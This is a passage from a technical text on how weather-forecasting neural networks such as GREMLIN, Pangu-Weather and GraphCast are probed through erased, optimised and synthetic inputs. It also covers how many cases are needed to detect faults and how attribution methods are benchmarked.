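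The replacements also differ in how natural they look. Zero is a sensible value for lightning, since most places have none at any given moment. In an infrared channel, zero could mean absolute zero, or an average temperature if the developers rescaled the data before training. An average lightning map has faint lightning everywhere, which no real scene has. Random values at every pixel create sharp edges, which may affect a network that responds to edges. A lightning map from another scene is realistic on its own but may put lightning under a clear sky.

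The network was not trained on such combinations, so its output for them can be almost arbitrary. A large effect may then be due to the strangeness of the input and be poor evidence about the role of lightning. One check is to compute a novelty score for the altered case relative to the training data. Another is to find real storms that resemble it, such as cold clouds that produced no lightning. If the network's estimates for these storms are close to its estimate for the altered one, the strangeness of the input probably doesn't explain the effect.

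### Two inputs that cover for each other

Erasing an input can have little effect even though the network relies on the information in it. Let $a$ be 1 if a radar image shows strong rotation and 0 if not, and let $b$ be the same for a hook echo. Suppose a network computes the tornado probability as

$$p=1-(1-0.9a)(1-0.9b).$$

Rotation and hook echoes usually occur together, so either one can stand in for the other. For a storm with both, the results are:

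| Rotation | Hook echo | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 99% |
| Erased | Kept | 90% |
| Kept | Erased | 90% |
| Erased | Erased | 0% |

Erasing either cue alone lowers the probability by only 9 percentage points, so an analyst who tried them one at a time might conclude that neither matters much. Erasing both lowers it by 99 points. Shapley values account for this by averaging each cue's effect over the possible orders of erasure. Each cue lowers the probability by 9 points if erased first and by 90 if erased second, so each gets a credit of 49.5 points.

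The same problem affects permutation importance. McGovern and colleagues give the extreme example of a predictor that is always exactly twice another, so either could seem unimportant when shuffled alone. The multipass version partly solves this. It shuffles each predictor in turn, keeps the most important one shuffled, and repeats the test on the rest. Once rotation stays shuffled, the importance of the hook echo becomes clear.

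In their tornado network with 17 predictors, relative humidity ranked second in the ordinary test but seventh in the multipass test. Beyond the top few predictors, the ordinary test gave nearly equal scores, because it left the other 16 predictors intact each time. In the multipass test, the network did no better than random guessing once nine predictors had been changed.

For the later GridRad network, Lagerquist ran both versions forwards and backwards. The backward versions start with every predictor shuffled and restore them one at a time. In the example above, restoring either cue would raise the probability from 0 to 90%, so both would look important. In all four versions, reflectivity and vorticity ranked as the most important predictors overall, and the north–south wind ranked as the most important part of the sounding. This supports the earlier inference that the radar image affects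 the forecast more than the sounding does, but not conclusively. Unless the analyst shuffles all the sounding variables together, the intact ones can supply information lost from the shuffled ones.

### Backward optimisation

With erasure, the analyst decides in advance what to change. Backward optimisation instead searches for a change that moves the forecast to a chosen value. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas backward optimisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

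1. Start with a real storm $X_0$ and choose a target probability $p^*$, such as 0 for one of the best hits.
2. Compute how a small change in each input value would affect the loss, a number that measures how far the result is from what the analyst wants.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

The search can also start from zeros or random noise, but McGovern and colleagues note that a real storm usually leads to a more realistic result. The simplest loss is $(p-p^*)^2$, where $p$ is the current probability. Lagerquist added penalties to keep the altered storm plausible:

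$$J=(p-p^*)^2+\lambda_2\lVert X-X_0\rVert^2+\lambda_m\sum_j\Big[\max(X_j^{\min}-X_j,0)^2+\max(X_j-X_j^{\max},0)^2\Big].$$

The $\lambda_2$ term grows with the distance from the original storm. The $\lambda_m$ terms are zero as long as every value $X_j$ stays within its physical limits, and they grow when, for example, reflectivity drops below 0 dBZ or relative humidity rises above 100%.

The network $y=5x_1+x_2$ shows why the search needs such limits. For the storm with lightning 1 and cloud coldness 3, the smallest change that brings the output from 8 to 0 lowers the lightning to −0.54 and the coldness to 2.69. Lightning changes more because the output is more sensitive to it, but negative lightning is impossible. If lightning is kept from going below zero, the coldness must also fall to zero, and the altered storm is then at a distance of 3.2 from the original instead of 1.6.

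### Turning tornado forecasts around

McGovern and colleagues first tried the method without penalties on their earlier tornado network. The search lowered the probability from near one to near zero for the 100 best hits, and raised it from near zero to near one for the 100 worst misses. It changed low-level reflectivity by up to 40 dBZ, which is a factor of 10,000 in the strength of the returned signal, and spectrum width by up to 4 metres per second.

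Changes in rotation were about 0.001 per second, which McGovern and colleagues describe as much subtler. But a change of that size could have doubled the strongest rotation in the misses' average map, which was only 0.0005 to 0.001 per second. Some of the altered reflectivity maps did not look realistic, and they suggested adding physical constraints.

With the penalties, Lagerquist lowered the mean tornado probability of the GridRad network's best hits from 99.2% to 6.9%. The search made several changes to the storms:

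- It weakened the radar signals in the core and the rotating updraft.
- It strengthened the signals around the edge of the storm, so that the storm stood less apart from its surroundings.
- It dried the air near the ground, which left less energy for a storm.
- It turned the low-level wind clockwise, which reduced the change in wind with height.

Meteorologists would expect all of these changes to make a tornado less likely. The changes also agree with the saliency maps, in which the probability rose with the strength of the core and fell with echo around the storm. But the search made all the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop of 92 percentage points.

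An analyst could find out by applying the changes separately, for example by adding the stronger echo around the edge without changing the core or the sounding. For the worst misses, the analyst could do the reverse and erase the neighbouring echo. If the network gives cells in lines low probabilities because of their neighbours, this should raise the probability.

When Lagerquist removed the penalties, the radar images and soundings contained a lot of fine-grained noise. The penalized versions were better but still imperfect. Lagerquist chose $\lambda_2=1$ and $\lambda_m=10$ after many trials and calls them fudge factors, with no assurance that other values would give more realistic storms. The limits also apply to each input value separately, so they cannot rule out impossible combinations of values that are each possible, such as strong rotation in a place with no storm.

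The noise matters because a small, carefully chosen disturbance with no physical meaning can often change a network's output drastically. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn found only adversarial examples when they searched for the input that maximizes GREMLIN's output. They suspect that the method suits classifiers better, because a class such as "tornadic" may have a typical pattern for the search to find, while an output pixel in GREMLIN may have none. A search that reaches its target therefore proves only that some change to the input is enough to produce the target output. Whether the change reveals a physical relationship depends on what it looks like and whether its parts have the expected effects on their own.

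### Cyclone Xynthia

Global AI weather models allow the same kind of experiment over several days. The gradient shows how a small change to today's weather would alter the forecast for a later day. Meteorologists have long computed such sensitivities with an adjoint, a companion to a physics-based model that traces small changes backwards in time. Higgs (2026) notes that saliency is closely related to this method. The adjoint method relies on the approximation that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, which generally holds for only a few days. Over shorter periods, an adjoint can still serve as a reference for an AI model.

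Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, made this comparison for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They used the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), a successor to FourCastNet that forecasts 73 variables in six-hour steps. The quantity of interest was the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead, averaged over $N$ grid points:

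$$K=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (u_i^2+v_i^2),$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the eastward and northward wind. They computed the gradient of $K$ through all six forecast steps and turned it into a change to the initial conditions:

$$\Delta X=0.4\,(F-X)^2\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial X}.$$

Here $X$ is the initial value of a variable and $F$ its forecast value after 36 hours, so the changes are larger where the weather was about to change most. They chose the factor of 0.4 to keep the changes about as large as the errors in real analyses, which are typically at most 1 metre per second for wind and 1 °C for temperature.

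Adding these changes made the storm stronger. The difference in kinetic energy was 5 to 25 m²/s² after 12 hours and 15 to 50 m²/s² after 36 hours, with a maximum of 70. In the unaltered forecast, the kinetic energy exceeded 200 m²/s² in places. Subtracting the same changes weakened the storm by almost the same amount. The response was therefore nearly proportional to the change, as it must be for a gradient to be a good guide to the effect of a larger change.

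Baño-Medina and colleagues also moved the same pattern of changes 20 degrees west, or 20 degrees west and 25 degrees north, to places where the gradient was small. The forecast hardly changed. This control shows that the storm responded to the location of the changes and would not have strengthened after just any disturbance of that size.

### How well the sensitive regions matched

Baño-Medina and colleagues took their physical reference from adjoint results that Doyle and colleagues had published in 2014 for the same storm. Both models were most sensitive to moisture along a narrow filament in an atmospheric river that stretched from the Azores towards Portugal. In both, more moisture in the filament and less on either side strengthened the winds. The maps for the north–south wind shared an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal. As the lead time increased from 24 to 48 hours, the AI model's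 sensitive regions moved west, as expected when the weather travels east.

Baño-Medina and colleagues judged the agreement between the two models only by eye. They did not calculate a score because the models started from different data, used partly different variables and had different resolutions. Xynthia was in SFNO's training data, but it made up only 0.01% of the samples, and they consider its influence on the weights negligible.

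The AI model's sensitivities were smoother than the physics-based model's and had lower peaks. The AI model was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere that have no known physical link to the winds near the surface, which may be a spurious correlation. Its strongest sensitivity was to geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces. The physics-based model derives geopotential from other variables instead of taking it as a separate input.

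Geopotential may substitute for other inputs here, as the hook echo did for rotation in the two-variable example. Geopotential is closely related to temperature and pressure in the atmosphere, so a network can learn to rely on it and use the other two less. Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that the links between variables in SFNO may not be fully consistent, and they found that surface pressure responded less than in the physics-based model. Changing an input can therefore have a realistic effect on wind but too weak an effect on pressure in the same forecast.

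### The 2021 heatwave ten days ahead

Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, started with a GraphCast forecast of the heatwave. As in backward optimisation, they used the gradient repeatedly to adjust the initial conditions and bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. This reduced the ten-day forecast error over the Pacific Northwest by more than 90%. The method requires the observed outcome, so it cannot improve a forecast in advance. The result shows that GraphCast could produce the heatwave from suitable initial conditions.

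Vonich and Hakim did not compare the sensitive regions with those of a physics-based model. An adjoint would help little ten days ahead, because it assumes that effects are proportional to the changes in the input, and that assumption fails long before then.

The improvement could have come from correcting errors in the original estimate of the weather, or from adding new errors that cancelled the network's own. Suppose the atmosphere doubles some initial value over ten days, while a network multiplies it by 1.8. The original estimate of the initial value is 10, which is correct. The outcome is 20, but the network forecasts 18. Optimisation raises the initial value to about 11.1, which is wrong but makes the network forecast 20.

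Trying the new starting point in another model helps distinguish the two explanations. A second network that also multiplies by 1.8 would improve just as much, but one that multiplies by 2.1 would get worse, with its forecast rising from 21 to 23.3. Vonich and Hakim found similar improvements in Pangu-Weather, which is evidence against attributing the improvements to errors peculiar to GraphCast. But both networks were trained on ERA5, so they may share some errors.

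Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) reported tests of more models in a conference abstract, *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*. They ran eight AI models from Vonich and Hakim's initial conditions, and from another set that had led ECMWF's physics-based model to forecast the heatwave 12 days ahead. The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. They also ran ensembles of 1,000 forecasts with NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with neural networks, and found that different initial conditions could lead to an accurate long-range forecast. They conclude that the optimised conditions may work by cancelling model error and need not be closer to the truth.

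The abstract gives no figures for the spread, so it is hard to say how much the improvement depends on the model. A more direct test would compare the optimised initial conditions with weather observations that ERA5 did not use. If the optimised conditions fit those observations better than ERA5 does, at least part of the change is a real correction.

Long lead times call for caution for another reason. In the atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly and eventually spoil the forecast. AI weather models strongly damp small-scale features, and their errors grow differently at first, as Hakim (2025) noted in a talk. These models have skill beyond the limit of physics-based ones, which Hakim takes as a sign that small scales do not limit the predictability of the real atmosphere. But the damping could instead mean that a small change to the initial conditions survives for ten days in a network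 when real turbulence would have overwhelmed it.

### Many histories for one event

Two groups have since used optimisation to create new extremes. *Extremes on Rewind* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whittaker and Di Luca made the 2021 heatwave more intense, while Hakim and Agrawal steered Hurricane Fiona onto a path more like Superstorm Sandy's. Lin and colleagues point out that such searches deliberately stay close to the original weather, so they can find one nearby starting point for an extreme event but not the full range of weather that could lead to it.

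Lin and colleagues therefore fixed the end of the event and used an AI model to fill in what came before. Their model, cBottle-video, generates 12 global weather maps covering 66 hours, all at once. Given only the last map, it produced 1,000 possible histories for each of three events: the 2021 heatwave, Sandy and Hurricane Ian. The histories differed almost as much at the start of the sequence as ordinary forecasts do at the end, with a spread in the height of the 500-hPa surface that was 84% to 89% as large.

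The real heatwave built up rapidly, but all 1,000 histories of it started too warm, by up to 5.8 °C, and then stayed roughly steady. The main pressure patterns at the start explained less than 10% of the variation in the starting temperature. For Sandy, they explained 48% of the variation in the storm's starting latitude, among the histories in which a tracking program found the storm in the first map.

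Lin and colleagues used the model without retraining it for this task and did not expect all the histories to be physically possible. The large spread is therefore only weak evidence that many different weather patterns could have produced the real heatwave. Running a sample of the histories forward in a physics-based model would show which still end in extreme heat.

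## Building synthetic inputs and simpler networks

If an analyst erases the lightning from a real storm, the input still contains ragged cloud edges and other storms nearby. To vary one property and hold everything else fixed, the analyst has to build the input from scratch. Another option is to keep the real inputs and train a simpler network that lacks one of the original's abilities. GREMLIN's developers did both to test what they had inferred from explanation maps.

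### GREMLIN's three strategies

The LRP maps had suggested to Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn that GREMLIN follows nearby lightning first, relies on cold cloud and cloud edges if there is no lightning, and otherwise estimates almost no echo. In *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020), Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller erased the lightning from one scene, and the relevance moved to the infrared channels, as expected. They described the relevance as following the sharpest temperature gradients, which are mostly cloud edges. Hilburn's dissertation, *GREMLIN* (2023), describes the relevance for the same scene and pixel as covering both the sharp gradients and the coldest cloud. Cold cloud and sharp edges are often only a few pixels apart, so a map can support either reading.

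Real scenes could not show whether a sharper cloud edge raises the estimate, because storms with sharp-edged clouds also tend to have very cold tops and a lot of lightning.

### An artificial thunderstorm

Hilburn and colleagues therefore built storms from a formula. A mature thunderstorm seen from above has an anvil, the broad sheet of cold cloud that spreads out at the top. It may also have an overshooting top, a smaller and colder dome where the updraft pushes through the anvil. The formula represents each by an elliptical bell shape, called a Gaussian, and adds the two:

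$$T=A_oG_o+A_iG_i,\qquad G=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\hat x^2}{2S^2}+\frac{\hat y^2}{2(\alpha S)^2}\right)^{p}\right].$$

The subscript $o$ stands for the outer shape, the anvil, and $i$ for the inner one, the overshooting top. Each has its own centre $(x_0,y_0)$ and its own settings:

- The **amplitude** $A$ sets how cold the cloud is. GREMLIN's main infrared channel runs from 0 for 300 K to 1 for 200 K, so a larger value means colder cloud.
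- The **size** $S$ sets how far the cloud extends.
- The **aspect** $\alpha$ is the ratio of the ellipse's two axes. A value of 1 gives a circle.
- The **orientation** $\theta$ turns the ellipse, through $\hat x=(x-x_0)\cos\theta-(y-y_0)\sin\theta$ and $\hat y=(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$.
- The **sharpness** $p$ sets how abruptly the cloud ends. A value of 1 gives an ordinary bell shape, and a large value gives a flat plateau with a steep edge.

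The table shows the effect of sharpness on a circular anvil with an amplitude of 0.5 and a size of 30 pixels, or 90 km. The edge here is the zone where the cloud signal falls from 90% to 10% of its maximum.

| Sharpness | Width of the edge | Temperature at the centre | Temperature 90 km from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 km | 250 K | 270 K |
| 2 | 84 km | 250 K | 261 K |
| 10 | 19 km | 250 K | 250 K |

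Each GREMLIN estimate depends on a window about 150 km wide. At a sharpness of 1, the edge alone would fill that window.

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn report searching more than 45,000 combinations of settings and recording the strongest echo that GREMLIN estimated for each. Sharpness ranged from 0.1 to 10, the anvil's size from 1 to 128 pixels, and the aspects from 0.1 to 10. In the storms with the strongest responses, the anvil and the overshooting top always had very sharp edges, and the top was much smaller than the anvil and close to the anvil's edge.

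Sharpness affected the estimate more than any other setting. An echo of 35 dBZ appeared only if the anvil's sharpness was at least 1 or the overshooting top was very sharp. Hilburn and colleagues put the top's required sharpness at around 8, while Hilburn's dissertation puts it at 4 or more.

In the strongest case, both sharpness values were 10, the highest in the search, so an even sharper storm might have produced a stronger echo. The dissertation lists all the settings for this case, and they place the overshooting top only about a third of the way from the anvil's centre to its edge, so "close to the edge" describes the group better than it describes this case. The search was also sparse, because the formula has about a dozen adjustable settings and a full grid of 45,000 combinations would allow only two or three values of each.

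The weakest responses came from patterns that do not look like real storms. Hilburn and colleagues conclude that GREMLIN has learned to recognize realistic overshooting tops, but that a cleverly built counterexample might still fool it. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn's unrestricted search produced adversarial examples of this kind, so the inputs that produce the strongest responses look like storms only when the search is limited to storm-like shapes.

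The experiment answers the question the real scenes left open, with one reservation. The last column of the table shows that raising the sharpness also makes most of the anvil colder, and GREMLIN appears to respond to cold cloud as well as to edges. A stricter test would adjust the size along with the sharpness to keep the area of cold cloud constant. The other infrared channels and the lightning map would also need values that suit the artificial cloud.

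### Networks that see one pixel at a time

To find out how much GREMLIN gains from spatial patterns, Hilburn and colleagues trained versions that could not use any. They replaced each three-by-three-pixel filter with a single-pixel one. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn's method also reduces the pooling and enlarging layers to one pixel. Each output pixel then depends only on the input values at the same place, as in older satellite methods. The change takes a few lines of code, but the network must be retrained from scratch.

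Hilburn and colleagues combined both filter sizes with three sets of inputs: the main infrared channel alone, that channel plus lightning, and all four channels. In a scene from 2 July 2019, the network with one-pixel filters and only the infrared channel outlined areas above 15 dBZ reasonably well but detected no echo above 35 dBZ. The network with larger filters and the same channel detected 24% of the pixels above 35 dBZ. Adding lightning more than doubled that share and reduced false alarms.

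The pattern was similar across all 448 validation scenes. For the strongest echoes, networks with neither spatial patterns nor lightning had a typical error of up to 25 dBZ. Lightning alone reduced it to 15 dBZ, and lightning with spatial patterns reduced it to 12 dBZ. Lightning improved the estimates less when the network could also use spatial patterns, so the two must carry some of the same information about where the strong echoes are. Adding lightning without spatial patterns made the estimates slightly worse for echoes between 20 and 35 dBZ.

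Training a network without an input tests something different from erasing that input. If an analyst erases the lightning from a scene, GREMLIN still has the weights it learned with lightning available. A network trained without lightning can learn substitutes that GREMLIN never uses, so that network's accuracy shows how much information the infrared images contain, but not how much of it GREMLIN uses.

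Shrinking the filters also removes most of the network's parameters. GREMLIN has 47,457, while the one-pixel version with all four channels has about 5,500, based on a count from its layers. This reduction is unlikely to have contributed to the loss of accuracy, because in Hilburn's later work, a model with even fewer parameters came close to GREMLIN's accuracy once it had spatial information.

### Interpretable GREMLIN

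That model, Interpretable GREMLIN, does not have the three strategies written into it. Hilburn instead took the operations that a network like GREMLIN performs internally, replaced the learned filters with fixed ones, and moved them to the front, where an analyst can see their results:

1. Make four versions of each of the four input maps: the original and three coarser ones, each with half the resolution of the one before.
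2. Apply four fixed filters to every version. One keeps the value itself, two measure the east–west and north–south gradients, and the last, the Laplacian, responds to edges and isolated points in any direction.
3. Enlarge the results to the original resolution. Each pixel now has $4\times4\times4=64$ numbers that describe it and its surroundings.
4. Estimate the echo from these numbers by regression.

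The east–west filter, for example, multiplies a pixel and its eight neighbours by

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and adds up the products. The sum is zero where the map is uniform and large where values rise or fall steeply from west to east.

The regression uses the 64 numbers $x_i$, their squares and all products of two:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{64}w_ix_i+\sum_{i\le j}w_{ij}\,x_ix_j .$$

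This makes $64+2{,}080=2{,}144$ weights. A direct formula gives the best weights after one pass through the data, so there is no gradual training. As with GREMLIN, Hilburn counted strong echoes more heavily.

Before step 1, Hilburn also raised each scaled input to a power to make its average relationship with the echo more linear. For lightning, the power is about 0.1, which turns a value at 1% of the scale into 0.63, so the presence of lightning matters far more than the amount.

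GREMLIN remained the most accurate model overall, but the regression's critical success index was close to GREMLIN's for all but the two highest echo thresholds, where the regression underestimated the area of strong echo. It also somewhat overestimated the area of weak echo. Hilburn then fed the same 64 numbers into a small neural network with 3,169 weights, which matched GREMLIN almost exactly for strong echoes. The regression therefore probably fell short there because of its simple formula, not because the 64 numbers lacked information.

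Nobody can take in 2,144 weights at a glance, and reading them one by one would be misleading anyway. Many of the 64 numbers nearly repeat one another, such as the same channel at two resolutions, so weight can move from one to the other with little effect on the estimate. Hilburn instead plotted the average echo against the 64 numbers, singly and in pairs, for the radar observations, GREMLIN and the simpler models. The plots agreed with the strategies found by LRP, and Hilburn counts five more that the explanation maps had missed. Some of the new patterns are:

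- **Direction.** Echoes are strongest where the gradient has a southwesterly orientation. Over the United States, winds aloft often carry the anvil northeastwards, which smooths the cloud's northeastern edge and leaves the southwestern edge sharp.
- **Distance from the edge.** Echoes are strongest where the cloud is cold at full resolution but warmer in the coarsest version, which places them a short way inside the cloud edge.
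- **Differences between channels.** The strongest echoes occur where the water-vapour channel is warmer than the main infrared channel, a known sign of an overshooting top.

The regression model certainly uses these numbers, because they are its only inputs. The evidence about GREMLIN is weaker. Any accurate network will give high estimates where real echoes are strong, so its average output will correlate with every feature that accompanies strong echoes, including features it does not use. An analyst could test the direction effect with the artificial storms by putting the sharp edge on the southwestern side, then on the northeastern side, and comparing GREMLIN's estimates.

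Hilburn suggests that if GREMLIN does depend on direction, it may do worse where the winds differ, for example in the tropics. The journal version, *Understanding Spatial Context in Convolutional Neural Networks using Explainable Methods* (2023), presents the interpretable model as a way to guarantee how a model will respond to new inputs. An analyst can calculate the response of a known formula in advance, but the response can still be wrong. Hilburn calculates that the full regression is highly sensitive to noise in its inputs and says it would need further work before operational use.

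### Artificial weather for a global model

Meteorologists have long tested physics-based models on simplified weather with a known outcome. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did the same with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than any day in the training data, and added a disturbance in one place.

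The network does not leave an average atmosphere unchanged, so they subtracted its drift at every step:

$$x_{t+1}=N(x_t)-\big[N(\bar x)-\bar x\big]+f .$$

Here $N$ is one step of the network, $\bar x$ is the average atmosphere, $x_t$ is the atmosphere at step $t$, and $f$ is a constant push that is zero except in the heating experiment. Suppose the network turns an average temperature of 15 °C into 15.4 °C, so the correction subtracts 0.4 °C at every step. If the experiment starts at 16 °C and the network returns 16.3 °C, the corrected value is 15.9 °C, and the disturbance has shrunk from 1 °C to 0.9 °C.

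| Artificial input | Expected physics | Response of Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 °C a day in the tropics around 120°E, in winter | Winds converge near the heating, and large waves spread to higher latitudes | Both occurred, and the waves grew for 20 days and were stronger in the winter hemisphere |
| A trough 5.5 km up, east of Japan, in winter | A surface cyclone forms to its east, and further troughs and ridges develop downstream | Both occurred within four days, along with small cyclones that resembled polar lows |
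| A dip in the 500-hPa surface with no wind around it | Air flows towards the dip, and the Earth's rotation turns it until it flows around the dip | The wind reached 5 m/s after one hour and about 10 m/s after three, and flowed nearly parallel to the height contours after six |
| A weak low over the tropical Atlantic, in late summer | It becomes a hurricane only if it is strong enough and the air is moist | Lows deeper than about 5 hPa intensified rapidly, and weaker ones did not |

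In every experiment Hakim and Masanam ran, the effects of a local disturbance spread gradually outwards. They had expected the network to fail by spreading the effects across the whole globe at once, since nothing in its training prevents this. The network also responded sensibly to changed conditions. The same trough produced much weaker cyclones in summer and no polar lows, and a strong Atlantic low decayed quickly after the researchers removed all the water vapour.

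The tests also revealed a flaw in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The rate of change jumped wherever one network took over from another, though the jumps did not appear to harm the later forecast.

Hakim and Masanam compared the network's responses with theory and earlier studies, not with the same experiments run in a physics-based model, so they could show that the patterns were right but not whether their strength and timing were. The four tests also differed in how unfamiliar they were to the network. They built the trough and the Atlantic low from statistical relationships in ERA5, so each had the winds and temperatures that normally go with it. The network could have handled these two by their resemblance to past weather. The dip without wind is harder to explain that way, because such a state hardly ever occurs outside the deep tropics.

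### Tests from 2025 and 2026

ECMWF has since extended the approach to ocean waves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a test in which patches of swell start in an otherwise calm ocean, far from active weather. Theory predicts how the swell should travel and how wind should raise new waves. The paper reports that the network captured the key processes.

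Other AI models have done less well on a different test, designed to show whether they can be used to plan new satellites and instruments. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) compares FourCastNet, Aurora, Prithvi WxC and GraphCast in 60-day forecasts. Partway through, the experimenters supplied perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure and left the other variables unchanged. These variables are linked in the real atmosphere, so correcting one should gradually improve the others. This happened in the two general-purpose "foundation" models, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that such corrections mostly fail. The paper concludes that the other models need more development before they are used for this kind of planning.

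*Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) added random noise to the starting conditions. The network still forecast the hurricane's track accurately, but it forecast the intensity and lifetime less accurately. It also produced coherent weather from incoherent starting conditions. This helps with forecasting from imperfect data, but it weakens the evidence from artificial inputs, because a plausible response to an artificial storm may show only that the network makes unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones.

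### Inputs unlike the training data

Synthetic inputs, like altered real ones, may be so unlike the training data that the network's response reveals little about its behaviour on real weather. This objection applies more strongly to failures than to successes. If GREMLIN had ignored the sharpness of an artificial cloud, it could have been because the cloud was odd. A correct response to an unfamiliar input is harder to dismiss, especially if it changes correctly when the input changes. Hakim and Masanam's Atlantic low is more convincing because it decayed without moisture. A network that turned every low in that area into a hurricane would have failed this test.

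Besides computing a novelty score, the analyst can start from a real storm, replace the real cloud with the artificial one in ten equal steps, and track the network's estimate at each step. A sudden jump would suggest that the network's training no longer constrains its estimates for such inputs.

Another check is to compare networks that differ only in their random starting weights, which tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and diverge elsewhere. Hilburn and colleagues trained 20 such networks while choosing how to weight the errors. Running the artificial storms through a similar set of networks with the final design would show whether a 35-dBZ echo requires about the same sharpness in all of them.

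An analyst studying a global model can give the same input to a physics-based one. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the AI model FuXi to find fast-growing disturbances to a tropical cyclone, then adds them to the starting conditions of WRF, a physics-based model, and compares how they grow in the two models. Such a comparison is not always possible. Hakim and Masanam point out that a dip without wind would set off rapid oscillations in a physics-based model, so that model probably could not run the test without modification.

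Some outputs are wrong whatever the input. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares AI, hybrid and physics-based weather models, cites AI forecasts with negative precipitation and proposes subtler checks, such as whether the energy budget balances. If an artificial input leads to negative rain, the network's output for that input cannot be trusted. However, a forecast can pass these checks and still be wrong.

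The most direct way to check GREMLIN is again to compare with similar real storms. An analyst could collect pairs of lightning-free storms with equally cold and extensive cloud, one with a sharp edge and one with a soft edge, and see whether GREMLIN's estimates differ by about as much as they do for the artificial storms. Radar observations of each pair would show whether the real echoes are stronger too.

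## What individual cases cannot show

The tornado network's four GridRad sets contain 400 of the 130,955 storm images in the test data (0.3%), and all 400 come from the ends of a ranking. An analyst could study all of them closely and still know little about the other 130,555.

### How many cases it takes to see a fault

Suppose that a share $q$ of a network's forecasts depends on a spurious cue, such as false echo near one radar. If an analyst draws $n$ cases at random, the chance that none of them has the fault is

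$$(1-q)^n .$$

With $q=0.05$ and 20 cases, that chance is 0.36, so more than a third of analysts who looked at 20 cases could not have noticed anything wrong.

| Share of forecasts with the fault | Random cases for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In practice, analysts need more than 59 cases, because one strange map looks like a fluke. At a 5% rate, it takes 93 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least two faulty forecasts. If the analyst recognizes the cue only half the time, it takes 119 cases to have a 95% chance of recognizing it at least once. The formula assumes independent cases, so they should come from different storms and preferably different days.

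If inspecting $n$ random cases reveals no faults, the share of faulty forecasts could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 100 cases, that is 3% of forecasts, or nearly 4,000 images in the GridRad test data.

Sets of cases chosen by rank, such as the 100 worst false alarms, do not support even this kind of estimate. A cue that raises the tornado probability to 99.9% could account for every case in that set while affecting fewer than one forecast in a thousand. The set could also contain no example of a cue that affects thousands of storms, if that cue only raises the probability from 20% to 40%.

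Random cases have an obvious drawback for rare events, since 59 random GridRad images would include only about two tornadic ones. Stratified sampling avoids this. The analyst draws random cases separately from the hits, misses, false alarms and correct nulls, then weights each group by its real size:

$$\hat q=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat q_h ,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of cases in group $h$, $N$ is the total, and $\hat q_h$ is the share of faulty forecasts in the sample from that group. Suppose an analyst draws 60 cases from each group and finds the false echo in 6 hits, 12 false alarms and nothing else. That is 7.5% of the sample, but the weighted estimate for the whole test set is only 0.55%. Even this figure is shaky, because 60 clean correct nulls leave room for a fault in up to 5% of that group, or about 6,000 images.

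A single case, however striking, cannot establish how often something happens, but some conclusions need only one case. For example, one storm that has no hook echo but receives a high probability refutes the claim that the network never gives a high probability without a hook echo.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Inspecting more cases does not help if the explanation method cannot show the difference that matters. Saliency gave nearly the same map for every GREMLIN scene, while LRP maps indicated three strategies. An analyst with only saliency maps could have inspected a thousand scenes and identified only the network's use of lightning.

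For a real forecast, nobody knows the correct explanation map, so it is hard to say which method to believe. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, made up a problem where the answer is known. They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid points and realistic correlations between places. The quantity to predict was a sum of separate contributions:

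$$y=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ is a bent line that passes through zero, so a point with normal temperature contributes nothing. The true contribution of point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. A dense network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained 99% of the variance in $y$ on the other 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear regression. Mamalakis and colleagues then correlated the explanation maps with the true contributions for every test case.

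*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a similar test for a convolutional network that classifies images by whether square or circular frames cover more of the image. When the reference is a blank image, frames of the shape that covers more should have positive scores, and frames of the other shape should have negative scores.

| Method | Dense network, temperature maps | Convolutional network, frames |
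|---|---|---|
| Saliency | about 0 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, positive products only | 0.58 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, both rules combined | – | 0.8–0.9 |

Saliency does not measure contributions, so its correlation of zero is a failure only when an analyst reads a saliency map as a list of contributions.

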